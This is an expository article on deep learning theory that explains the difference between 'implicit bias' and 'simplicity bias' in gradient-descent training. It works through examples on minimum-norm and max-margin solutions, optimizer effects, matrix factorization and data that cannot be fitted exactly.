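# Implicit bias and simplicity bias in neural network training: how the two terms differ and what each covers

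## What do "implicit bias" and "simplicity bias" mean, and why separate them?

In deep learning theory, "implicit bias" and "simplicity bias" both describe how gradient descent leads a neural network to some solutions rather than others for reasons that are not in the training objective. Researchers mostly use "implicit bias" for the choice among solutions that fit the training examples exactly. "Simplicity bias" is a tendency toward simple functions, which appears early in training and sometimes persists even when the network never fits its examples exactly. Many papers treat the two as the same thing. Psychologists use "implicit bias" in an unrelated sense, for the automatic and unconscious association of traits with social groups, which *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) surveys for language models.

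### Many exact fits, one training run

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Let $\theta$ stand for all of them together and $N_\theta(x)$ for the output on an input $x$. The training loss is the average error on the $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(N_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In regression, where the labels $y_i$ are real numbers, the error $\ell$ is usually the squared difference between output and label. In classification with labels $+1$ and $-1$, a common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y N_\theta(x)})$, which is small when the output has the right sign and is far from zero.

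Gradient descent starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and repeats the step $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often work with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, because it is easier to analyse.

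A network is overparametrized when it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation. In regression, this means zero training loss. In classification, it means zero training error and a loss that tends to zero but never reaches it, because the logistic loss is positive for every finite output. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights can keep lowering the loss indefinitely.

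The straight line $y = x$ passes through the three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve $y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$ for every number $c$, because the added term is zero at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. All these functions have zero training loss, but they differ widely away from the three points. At $x = 3$, the line gives 3, the curve with $c = 1$ gives 9, and the curve with $c = -1$ gives $-3$. The training loss gives no reason to choose one value of $c$ over another, yet a training run ends with one particular function.

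Belkin (2021) likewise argues in *Fit without fear* that the training data cannot explain why one exact fit generalizes (predicts well on new examples) and another does not, since both fit the data equally well. He illustrates this with a one-dimensional model, a weighted sum of randomly chosen kinked functions. With 3 parameters, the model gives a decent rough fit. With 30, slightly more than it needs to hit every point, it overfits. With 3,000, it still hits every point, but the curve looks smooth. Belkin explains that the larger model can produce every exact fit the smaller one can, and others, so its smoothest exact fit is at least as smooth. This helps only if the fitting procedure chooses the smoothest exact fit or one close to it. In Belkin's example it does, because the procedure selects the exact fit with the smallest weights, but nobody writes such a rule into a neural network's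 training objective.

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained increasingly wide networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits. Training error reached zero with 32 hidden units, but test error kept falling as the layer grew wider. Under the older view that the number of weights controls overfitting, it should have risen. Test error also fell past the point of exact fit in a variant with small training sets and five percent of the labels randomly changed. The experimenters used no penalty on large weights and ran training to convergence, so neither a penalty nor early stopping could explain the results. They concluded that training tends toward a "low complexity" global minimum (a point with the lowest attainable training loss), even though the vast majority of a large network's global minima would overfit badly. They did not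 know what the relevant measure of complexity was, but guessed that it was some norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights.

This is the phenomenon that the narrow use of "implicit bias" covers. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey, gives the research programme a precise form for regression. The aim is to find a function $R$ such that, if gradient flow converges to weights $\theta^*$ with zero training loss, then

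$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) = 0$$

So $R$ is the implicit criterion that determines which of the equally good fits training reaches. For linear regression started from zero weights, $R$ is the length of the weight vector, and training ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. The best-known counterpart in classification is that a linear classifier trained on separable data, which some linear classifier can label without error, tends toward the max-margin solution. This solution's boundary has the largest possible distance (the margin) from the nearest training point.

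### What happens when there is no exact fit

Vardi's formula begins with an "if", and changing one training point gives a case outside that condition. If measurement noise moved the middle point from (1, 1) to (1, 1.6), no straight line would pass through all three points. The simplest polynomial that does is the parabola $y = 2.2x - 0.6x^2$, and adding $c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$ gives infinitely many others. The ordinary least squares (OLS) line, the straight line with the smallest squared error, is $y = x + 0.2$. It misses the three points by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so its training loss is 0.08. At $x = 3$ the parabola gives 1.2 and the line gives 3.2. If the true function is $y = x$, the correct value is 3, so the line's prediction is much closer.

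An implicit bias in the narrow sense determines whether training produces the parabola or one of the wigglier curves that also fit the data exactly. It cannot lead to the line, because the line is not an exact fit. If a network with more than enough capacity to fit the data exactly still ends at the line, we need a different description.

Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that this happens in one restricted setting. Given enough examples, a two-layer network of ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) ends close to the OLS solution, however wide the network is. In discussing this theorem, they write that implicit bias and simplicity bias "often refer to the same behavior in the literature", but that implicit bias "is generally considered in the regime of interpolation", while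 simplicity bias "still exists in absence of interpolation".

The distinction comes from that single sentence in a conference paper, and it is a proposal that the field has not settled on. The phrase "generally considered" describes the setting other researchers have studied, and does not rule out an implicit bias where training never reaches an exact fit.

Boursier and Flammarion are correcting the account given by earlier studies, which mostly described simplicity bias as an order of learning, in which a network first learns simple features, such as a linear trend, and more complex ones later. In those studies the network eventually interpolated, fitting whatever noise remained. Simplicity was a temporary phase, so "simplicity bias" could describe the start of training and "implicit bias" the end without much risk of confusion. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting the network never interpolates,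 so the simple function is also the final one. They point to similar observations in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and in in-context learning, where a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt.

The separation matters for two reasons. First, a theorem that assumes convergence to zero loss gives no information about a network that converges elsewhere, so anyone who explains good generalization by a minimum norm or a maximum margin has to check first that training converged to zero loss. Second, ending at a higher loss needs more explanation than breaking a tie. When several solutions have the same training loss, some tie-breaker has to exist, and it doesn't raise the loss. In the example above, ending at the OLS line leaves the loss 0.08 higher than the network could achieve. Since gradient descent is meant to lower the loss, we need to explain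 what prevents it from doing so, which no theory of tie-breaking does.

### Regularization and inductive bias

The distinction between breaking ties and giving up fit appeared under other names before the 2025 proposal. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) complain that people use "regularization" and "inductive bias" interchangeably, and suggest keeping them apart. Regularization, in their sense, changes the function's output on the training data. For example, a penalty on large weights or an early stop gives up some fit in the hope of better predictions on new data. Inductive bias favours certain functions "without affecting their output on the training data". In the three-point example, choosing the OLS line is regularization, and choosing the parabola over wigglier curves that fit the points equally well is inductive bias.

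They wanted the distinction because of their experiments with kernel machines, models whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. On six real data sets and two synthetic ones, kernel machines that fitted the training data exactly still did well on test data, even with a high level of label noise, and stopping early improved them slightly at best. Trading fit for simplicity cannot explain that performance, because these machines made no such trade. The remaining explanation is the particular exact fit they arrived at.

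The newer distinction differs slightly from this one. A network that settles at the OLS line fits its training examples less closely than it could. By Belkin and colleagues' standard, that is regularization, even though nobody added a penalty or stopped training early. A network that interpolates its data with the smoothest available function shows inductive bias. Boursier and Flammarion's "simplicity bias" can cover both cases, since they say that it persists without interpolation, but not that it occurs only then.

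"Implicit regularization" has the least settled meaning of the neighbouring terms. Neyshabur and colleagues used it for the steering of training toward low-complexity global minima, which sacrifices no fit to the training data. Belkin and colleagues used it for early stopping and similar methods, which do sacrifice some fit, and argued that implicit regularization in this sense could not explain the success of interpolating models. Vardi uses it as a synonym for implicit bias. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of why exact fits generalize, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) adopt Belkin's contrast and remark in a footnote that an influential 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues seems to use the term in both senses. The term is still in use, as the title of *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) shows.

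"Inductive bias" ordinarily means anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another, whether the source is the architecture, the optimizer or an explicit penalty. This is much broader than Belkin's use of the term. Implicit bias and simplicity bias are both inductive biases in this broader sense, so calling them that adds no information about either.

### How loosely people use the two terms

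*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity bias as the tendency of standard training procedures such as SGD to find simple models. The definition does not mention interpolation. The abstract refers to earlier settings that "use SB [simplicity bias] to justify why neural networks generalize well", and cites the same works that the introduction credits with the max-margin result for linear networks. The standard example of implicit bias therefore appears as a case of simplicity bias. The related-work section also refers to "SGD's implicit bias towards simplicity" under a heading on the implicit bias of SGD. In the paper's experiments, however, networks end up with small margins because they rely on the simplest feature, so it is rather awkward to use one name for both this tendency and the tendency to maximize the margin.

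Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, write that the max-margin result "can be seen as a form of simplicity bias", because a straight boundary with the widest margin is less complicated than a wiggly one that divides the same examples correctly. This reasoning does not quite fit the theorem, which is about linear classifiers, whose boundaries are all straight. The theorem shows that training picks one straight boundary over other straight boundaries, and whether the one with the widest margin is also the simplest depends on what one means by simple.

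Titles are no more consistent. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) has the subtitle "On the Implicit Bias of Adam and SGD" (Adam is another widely used optimizer), yet its survey of related work covers implicit bias and simplicity bias under separate headings. Two works in the bibliography of *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) have titles that depart from the proposed distinction in opposite ways. One is titled "Gradient descent on two-layer nets: Margin maximization and simplicity bias". The other is titled "The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data", although a linear classifier has no exact fit to choose on such data.

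Recent definitions of simplicity bias differ on whether it applies only among functions that fit the data equally well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it a tendency "to favor simple functions over complex ones", with no condition on the fit. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones are "equally compatible with the data", which again sounds like tie-breaking. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes similarities between SGD's simplicity biases and its implicit biases but discusses them separately.

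### Three ways to draw the line

Much of this disorder comes from the fact that authors who do separate the terms separate them on different grounds.

Boursier and Flammarion separate the two terms by whether the network interpolates its training data. This can be checked by looking at the training loss, although a run that has not reached zero loss when training stops may only be slow. The distinction also doesn't match earlier usage, since papers on nonseparable data had "implicit bias" in their titles years before the proposal.

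Other authors distinguish the terms by cause. Vardi attributes implicit bias to gradient-based algorithms, and so to the optimizer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a preference for simple functions "even before training", which places it in the architecture, because a network with random weights already tends to compute a simple function. Not everyone follows this division between optimizer and architecture. Shah and colleagues attribute simplicity bias to the training procedure, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* uses "implicit biases" for the effects of choices in a model's design and describes simplicity bias as more of a "design goal". The causes also cannot always be separated, because the mechanism that Boursier and Flammarion describe depends on both small starting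 weights, which belong to the training procedure, and ReLU units, which belong to the architecture.

The remaining way to separate the terms is by description. Sterkenburg and colleagues break the usual explanation of interpolating networks into steps. The first is to identify which exact fit the algorithm selects, such as the one with the smallest norm. The second is to interpret that preference as a preference for simplicity. The claim that this preference helps generalization needs a separate argument. On this view, "implicit bias" is the neutral term for what training selects, and "simplicity bias" adds the judgement that the selected fit is simple. Chang and Khanna's remark on margins is a clear example of the second step, because it changes only how the behaviour is described.

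The lines by regime, by cause and by description are independent. The max-margin result falls under implicit bias by regime and by cause, and may or may not count as simplicity bias by description. A network with random weights has not been trained, so the question of whether it interpolates its training data doesn't apply, but the line by cause still classifies it. The line by regime is the most directly relevant to which theorems apply to a given network.

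| Behaviour | Exact fit to the training data? | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression from zero weights ends at the minimum-norm solution | Yes | Implicit bias or implicit regularization; inductive bias for Belkin and colleagues |
| A linear classifier on separable data tends to the max-margin solution | Yes, with loss tending to zero | Implicit bias; also simplicity bias for Shah and colleagues and Chang and Khanna |
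| A linear classifier on nonseparable data settles on a direction | No | Implicit bias, against the line by regime |
| A network learns a nearly linear function first and complex ones later | Not yet | Simplicity bias |
| A network with room to interpolate ends near the OLS solution | No | Simplicity bias for Boursier and Flammarion |
| A network with random weights tends to compute a simple function | Does not arise | Simplicity bias, or inductive bias of the architecture |
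| A weight penalty or an early stop leaves some training error | No | Regularization, often "implicit" for the early stop |

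## Which solution does gradient descent choose, with and without an exact fit?

It is easiest to work out which solution gradient descent chooses for linear models, because a few lines of algebra show where training ends and why. Most later theory tries to extend one of two linear results, one for regression and one for classification, to neural networks, other optimizers or messier data.

### Linear regression and the shortest exact fit

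A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. With squared error, the gradient of its training loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Every term in this sum is a number times a training input, so a gradient step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they always have the form $\sum_i a_i x_i$, so they stay in the span of the inputs.

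Suppose training converges to an exact fit $w^*$. Any other exact fit gives the same outputs on the training data, so it equals $w^* + v$ for some nonzero vector $v$ with $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. Since $w^*$ is a sum of multiples of the inputs, $v$ is also perpendicular to $w^*$, and $\|w^* + v\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|v\|^2$ by the Pythagorean theorem. Every other exact fit therefore has a larger norm, so $w^*$ is the minimum-norm solution.

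If the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, the weights fit it exactly when $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Starting from zero with step size 0.05, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining distance each time, and converges to (1, 2), which has length 2.24. The weights (5, 0) fit equally well but have length 5, and gradient descent from zero cannot reach them because they are not a multiple of (1, 2).

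Gradient descent can reach the other solutions from a different starting point. The point (4, −2) is at right angles to the input, so training that starts there leaves this part of the weights unchanged, adds (1, 2) and ends at (5, 0). In linear least squares, gradient methods end at the solution nearest to the starting point, which Lyu and Li (2019) mention among earlier results in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Reaching the minimum-norm solution therefore depends as much on starting at zero as on using gradient descent. Momentum and random sampling of examples make no difference here, since those steps are also combinations of the inputs.

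### Linear classification and the largest margin

On separable data, larger weights keep lowering the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector, which can converge even as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) derived the limiting direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

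Write $z_n = y_n x_n$, which folds the label into the input, so that a classifier is right on example $n$ when $w \cdot z_n > 0$. Their theorem gives the weights after $t$ steps as

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot z_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older method that maximizes the margin explicitly. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest, so $w(t)$ converges in direction to $\hat{w}$. The theorem holds for every linearly separable data set, every starting point and every small enough step size. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that falls off exponentially, like that of the logistic loss. Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the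 limiting direction, because the weights grow until their initial values are negligible.

The exponential tail is what brings in the margin. For the exponential loss $e^{-w \cdot z}$, summed over the examples, the downhill direction is

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_n e^{-w \cdot z_n} z_n$$

Let $w = g\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $g$ is a growing length. Example $n$ then contributes to the gradient with weight $e^{-g\, u \cdot z_n}$. If the nearest example has $u \cdot z = 1$ and another has $u \cdot z = 1.5$, the second contributes $e^{-g/2}$ times as much as the first, or about 1/22,000 as much when $g = 20$. After enough training, almost all of the gradient comes from the nearest examples. The weights then grow as a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that characterizes the support vector machine's solution.

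Two examples, $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 2)$, are enough to show the process in full. The summed exponential loss is $e^{-w_1} + e^{-2w_2}$, and gradient flow obeys $\dot{w}_1 = e^{-w_1}$ and $\dot{w}_2 = 2e^{-2w_2}$. Starting from zero, the solution is

$$w_1 = \log(1 + t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 4t)$$

At first the weights move in the direction (1, 2), because the larger example contributes more to the gradient. That example soon has the larger output, and its contribution shrinks faster. The max-margin solution is the shortest weight vector with $w_1 \ge 1$ and $2w_2 \ge 1$, which is $\hat{w} = (1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, in the direction (2, 1).

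| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_2/w_1$ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | near 0 | near 0 | 2 | 0.447 | 2 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 0.839 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.876 | 0.0000013 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0 |

Between the second row and the third, the loss falls by a factor of about 10,000, while the ratio closes only two thirds of its remaining gap. The ratio would not fall to 0.51 until $t$ is about $10^{30}$. This matches the general rates that Soudry and colleagues prove. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the margin approaches its maximum only like $1/\log t$, so the loss has to become exponentially small before the margin gets close to that maximum.

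They use this to explain why people keep training a classifier long after it stops making training errors. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they report that the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs (passes through the data) to 8.9% after 4,000, while the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, which looks like overfitting. The theory predicts both trends. If the max-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the loss on that example grows with the length of the weights, like $\log t$, even though their direction may still be improving. But most of the improvement came before the exact fit. The held-out error was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when the training error was still 0.07%, so the slow growth of the margin accounts for very little of the gain in this run.

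For logistic regression, the steps don't have to be small. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that any constant step size leads to the same margin, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. In nonlinear networks, however, a large step size can prevent training from reaching an exact fit.

### Networks and the stationary points of the margin problem

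Lyu and Li extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside a layer) are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The label times the network's output on example $n$ is $q_n(\theta) = y_n N_\theta(x_n)$. Scaling up the weights scales up every output, so the natural quantity is the normalized margin, $\min_n q_n(\theta) / \|\theta\|^L$.

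Their theorems apply once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow on the exponential loss summed over the examples, the quantity $\log(1/L(\theta))/\|\theta\|^L$ never decreases. This is a smoothed version of the normalized margin, and the gap between the two vanishes as the weights grow. As in the linear case, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. In convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, the normalized margin kept rising after the exact fit, but only to about 0.00018 in 10,000 epochs. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a loss below $10^{-800}$.

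What the direction of the weights tends to is harder to describe. The margin problem for a network is to minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ subject to $q_n(\theta) \ge 1$ for every $n$. Lyu and Li prove that any limiting direction belongs to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem. Where the outputs are differentiable, a KKT point is a weight vector that satisfies the constraints together with

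$$\theta = \sum_n \lambda_n \nabla q_n(\theta), \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_n = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ q_n(\theta) > 1$$

These conditions are the equivalent of "the gradient is zero" for a problem with constraints. They mean that no small change in the weights reduces their norm, to first order, without pushing some example below the required output. Meeting them guarantees the largest margin in a linear model, because the problem is convex, but not in a network, for the same reason that a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum.

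A four-weight network with output $u_1 v_1 x_1 + u_2 v_2 x_2$, trained on the single example $x = (1, 2)$ with label $+1$, can satisfy the KKT conditions without minimizing the length of its weight vector. The weights $u_1 = v_1 = 1$, $u_2 = v_2 = 0$ satisfy the conditions with $\lambda = 1$ and have squared length 2, but $u_1 = v_1 = 0$, $u_2 = v_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same output with squared length 1. The first solution is not even a local minimum, because raising $u_2$ and $v_2$ to a small number $\epsilon$ allows $u_1$ and $v_1$ to shrink, which reduces the squared length to $2 - 2\epsilon^2$. Gradient flow still converges to the direction of the first solution if $u_2$ and $v_2$ start at exactly zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so both stay at zero.

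In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show that for fully connected linear networks of any depth, the limit is a global optimum of the margin problem. For diagonal linear networks, the type in the example, the limit may not even be a local optimum, though at depth two it is a global optimum if no neuron's weights vanish in the limit. Most of their counterexamples also depend on a special starting point, but a more important one does not. For two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, they construct a data set on which training from random weights has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

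They also credit Ji and Telgarsky with proving in 2020 that the direction of the weights converges in such networks, a question Lyu and Li had left open. Homogeneity alone does not guarantee this, since Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. So for ReLU networks, the theory establishes that the weights converge in direction and that the smoothed margin never falls along the way, but not that the final margin is the largest available.

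Even when training finds the largest margin, the function it learns depends on the architecture. A fully connected linear network trained on the example above tends to the direction (1, 2), as a plain linear model would. The largest-margin solution for the diagonal network puts all the weight on the second input. Both networks can compute the same linear functions, but their solutions differ because the length of the weights measures a different property of the function in each.

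### How the optimizer changes the solution

The results above are for gradient descent, and other optimizers can reach different solutions on the same data. Soudry and colleagues saw this with Adam, which had not reached the max-margin direction on a small data set after two million epochs.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of the squared gradient ($v$), and moves the weight by $\eta\, m / (\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon)$. The stability constant $\varepsilon$, $10^{-8}$ by default, prevents division by zero. When the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ is close to its absolute value. Their ratio is then roughly $+1$ or $-1$, so every weight moves by about the same amount however large its gradient is.

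On the regression example with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, an idealized optimizer that uses only the signs of the gradient raises both weights equally and reaches (1.67, 1.67), while gradient descent reaches (1, 2). Among all exact fits, the sign-based solution minimizes the largest weight. In classification with the single example $z = (1, 2)$, gradient descent moves along (1, 2) and the sign-based optimizer along (1, 1). Which direction has the larger margin depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Dividing the output by their ordinary length (the $\ell_2$ norm) gives 2.24 for gradient descent and 2.12 for the sign-based optimizer. Dividing by the largest weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) gives 2.5 and 3, respectively.

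Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without the stability constant maximizes this $\ell_\infty$ margin for linear classifiers if it uses the full data set at every step and its step sizes shrink suitably. With step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ for $a$ below 1, Adam's gap to the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin shrinks polynomially in $t$, which is faster than gradient descent, whose gap to its own maximum margin shrinks as $1/\log t$.

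The stability constant $\varepsilon$ reverses the result, at least in principle. As the loss tends to zero, the gradients eventually become much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The denominator is then nearly constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent and the direction tends to the $\ell_2$ max-margin solution, as earlier work had proved. Zhang and colleagues left $\varepsilon$ out because few people train long enough for it to matter. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. With step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ and $a$ between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps come to resemble gradient steps after on the order of $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1/(1-a)}$ iterations, which is modest even for tiny $\varepsilon$. At that time the classifier still nearly maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin. The number of iterations needed to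 reach a given better $\ell_2$ margin grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

The delay occurs because the weights have reached a length of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ by the time Adam's steps become close to gradient steps. Turning such a long vector requires adding a comparable length in a new direction, and under gradient-like steps the distance travelled grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. In Fan and Szepesvári's experiments on synthetic data, with the smallest $\varepsilon$ they tried ($10^{-11}$), the steps had come within about 6% of gradient steps while 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained. Both theorems about Adam are right, but practical runs may never approach the limit that the second describes.

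SGD keeps the $\ell_2$ bias of gradient descent at any batch size, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that Adam can lose its $\ell_\infty$ bias when it processes one example at a time. Its running average then tracks the squares of the individual examples' gradients, which differ from the square of the overall gradient. In their clearest case, all the coordinates of each example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2) or (3, 3, −3, −3). Each example then adds the same amount to the running average for every weight, so Adam scales all the weights' updates equally. They prove that Adam, cycling through such examples one by one, tends to the $\ell_2$ max-margin classifier if the loss tends to zero. On general data, the limit depends on the data set. Signum, a simpler optimizer that moves by the sign of the averaged gradient,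 keeps the $\ell_\infty$ bias at every batch size if its averaging is slow enough.

### Matrix factorization and the limits of norms

In each linear case, training minimizes some norm or maximizes a margin relative to one. Neyshabur and colleagues had guessed in 2014 that a norm also explained the behaviour of networks. Matrix factorization is one of the simplest settings for testing this guess. The task is to fill in a matrix from a few known entries. The model is a product of two or more matrices, which is equivalent to a linear network with several layers. Training minimizes the squared error on the known entries and leaves the unknown entries free.

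The first conjecture, which Soudry and colleagues attribute to Gunasekar and colleagues in 2017, was that gradient descent with very small initial weights and very small steps reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. A small nuclear norm usually goes with a low rank, so the conjecture would have explained why factorized models often recover low-rank matrices.

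Arora, Cohen, Hu and Luo (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found evidence against it. When few entries were known, gradient descent ended at matrices with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank, a smooth count of the singular values that matter. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then gave a small example that rules out every norm at once. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

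$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every norm is smallest at some finite value of the missing entry. The nuclear norm, for instance, is $\sqrt{x^2 + 4}$ when the missing entry is $x$, so it is smallest at $x = 0$. If the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant and the factors start suitably balanced in size, gradient flow keeps the determinant positive, so $w_{11} w_{22} > w_{12} w_{21}$ throughout training. As the loss tends to zero, the right-hand side tends to 1 and $w_{22}$ tends to 0, so $w_{11}$ must grow without limit, and every norm of the matrix grows with it. The larger singular value grows while the smaller one tends to zero, so the effective rank falls towards 1.

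The example is contrived, and if the determinant starts out negative, nothing forces the missing entry to grow. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that training always minimizes some norm. It shows that the function $R$ in Vardi's definition of implicit bias cannot always be a norm, but it does not rule out other functions. A function closer to rank fits this case better. Rank is also a natural measure of simplicity, so many people would call this implicit bias, in the narrow sense, a simplicity bias.

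### Data that no model can fit exactly

All of these results assume an exact fit, or a loss that tends to zero. Boursier and Flammarion proposed using that assumption to distinguish the two terms. But part of the theory does not need it, and the regression example shows why.

Suppose the input (1, 2) occurs twice in the training data, once with label 4 and once with label 6. No function can fit both examples. The lowest possible loss is 1, and all weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ attain it. The average gradient is the same as for a single example with label 5, so gradient descent from zero follows the same path as before and ends at (1, 2). The proof needs hardly any change, because it used the exact fit only to conclude that two solutions agree on the training inputs. Any two minimizers of the squared error also agree on those inputs, whatever the minimum is.

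Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, established the corresponding result for linear classification without assuming that the data are separable. They divide the examples into two groups. An example belongs to the separable group if some weight vector classifies it correctly without putting any other example on the wrong side of the boundary. The remaining examples form the conflicting group, where any weight vector that classifies one example correctly must misclassify another. On the conflicting group, the loss has a single finite optimum, $\bar{v}$. On the separable group, the loss can go to zero, and $\bar{u}$ is the max-margin direction for those examples among the directions that leave the outputs on the conflicting examples unchanged.

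Gradient descent from zero then approaches the ray

$$\{\, \bar{v} + r\,\bar{u} \;:\; r \ge 0 \,\}$$

One part of the weights converges to $\bar{v}$, and the rest grows like $\log t$ in the direction $\bar{u}$. If all the data are separable, $\bar{v}$ is zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier max-margin result. If none are, $\bar{u}$ is absent and training converges to the finite optimum.

In a dataset of four examples with two features, three have the input (1, 0), two of them with label $+1$ and one with label $-1$, and the fourth has the input (0, 1) and label $+1$. With the logistic loss, the first weight contributes $2\log(1 + e^{-w_1}) + \log(1 + e^{w_1})$ to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{w_1} = 2$, so $w_1$ tends to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At that value the model assigns probability 2/3 to the label $+1$ for the input (1, 0), which matches the label's frequency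 among those three examples. The second weight grows without bound because no example with the input (0, 1) has the label $-1$. Under gradient flow on the average loss, it is about 5.5 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 12.4 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The average loss tends to 0.48, and the training error stays at one in four.

With only one separable feature, there is no choice of direction. If the two examples from the earlier table replace the fourth example, on two features of their own, many directions drive their loss to zero. Gradient descent again tends to the direction (2, 1) on those features, while $w_1$ settles at $\log 2$. This is the full choice that the narrow definition describes, even though no classifier can interpolate the data set. Ji and Telgarsky call this choice implicit bias in the statement of their theorem.

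The finite part of the solution depends on the loss. With the exponential loss instead of the logistic, the same two-to-one conflict gives $w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, about 0.35, because the exponential loss penalizes the one wrong label more heavily. The growing part has the same direction on the separable features for both losses.

### Next-token prediction

Conflicting labels are normal in the text used to train language models. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones, and the same context can have several continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". A model that assigns probability 1 to one of them is wrong about the others. The lowest possible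 loss is the entropy of the continuations in the training text, which is zero only if every context has a single continuation.

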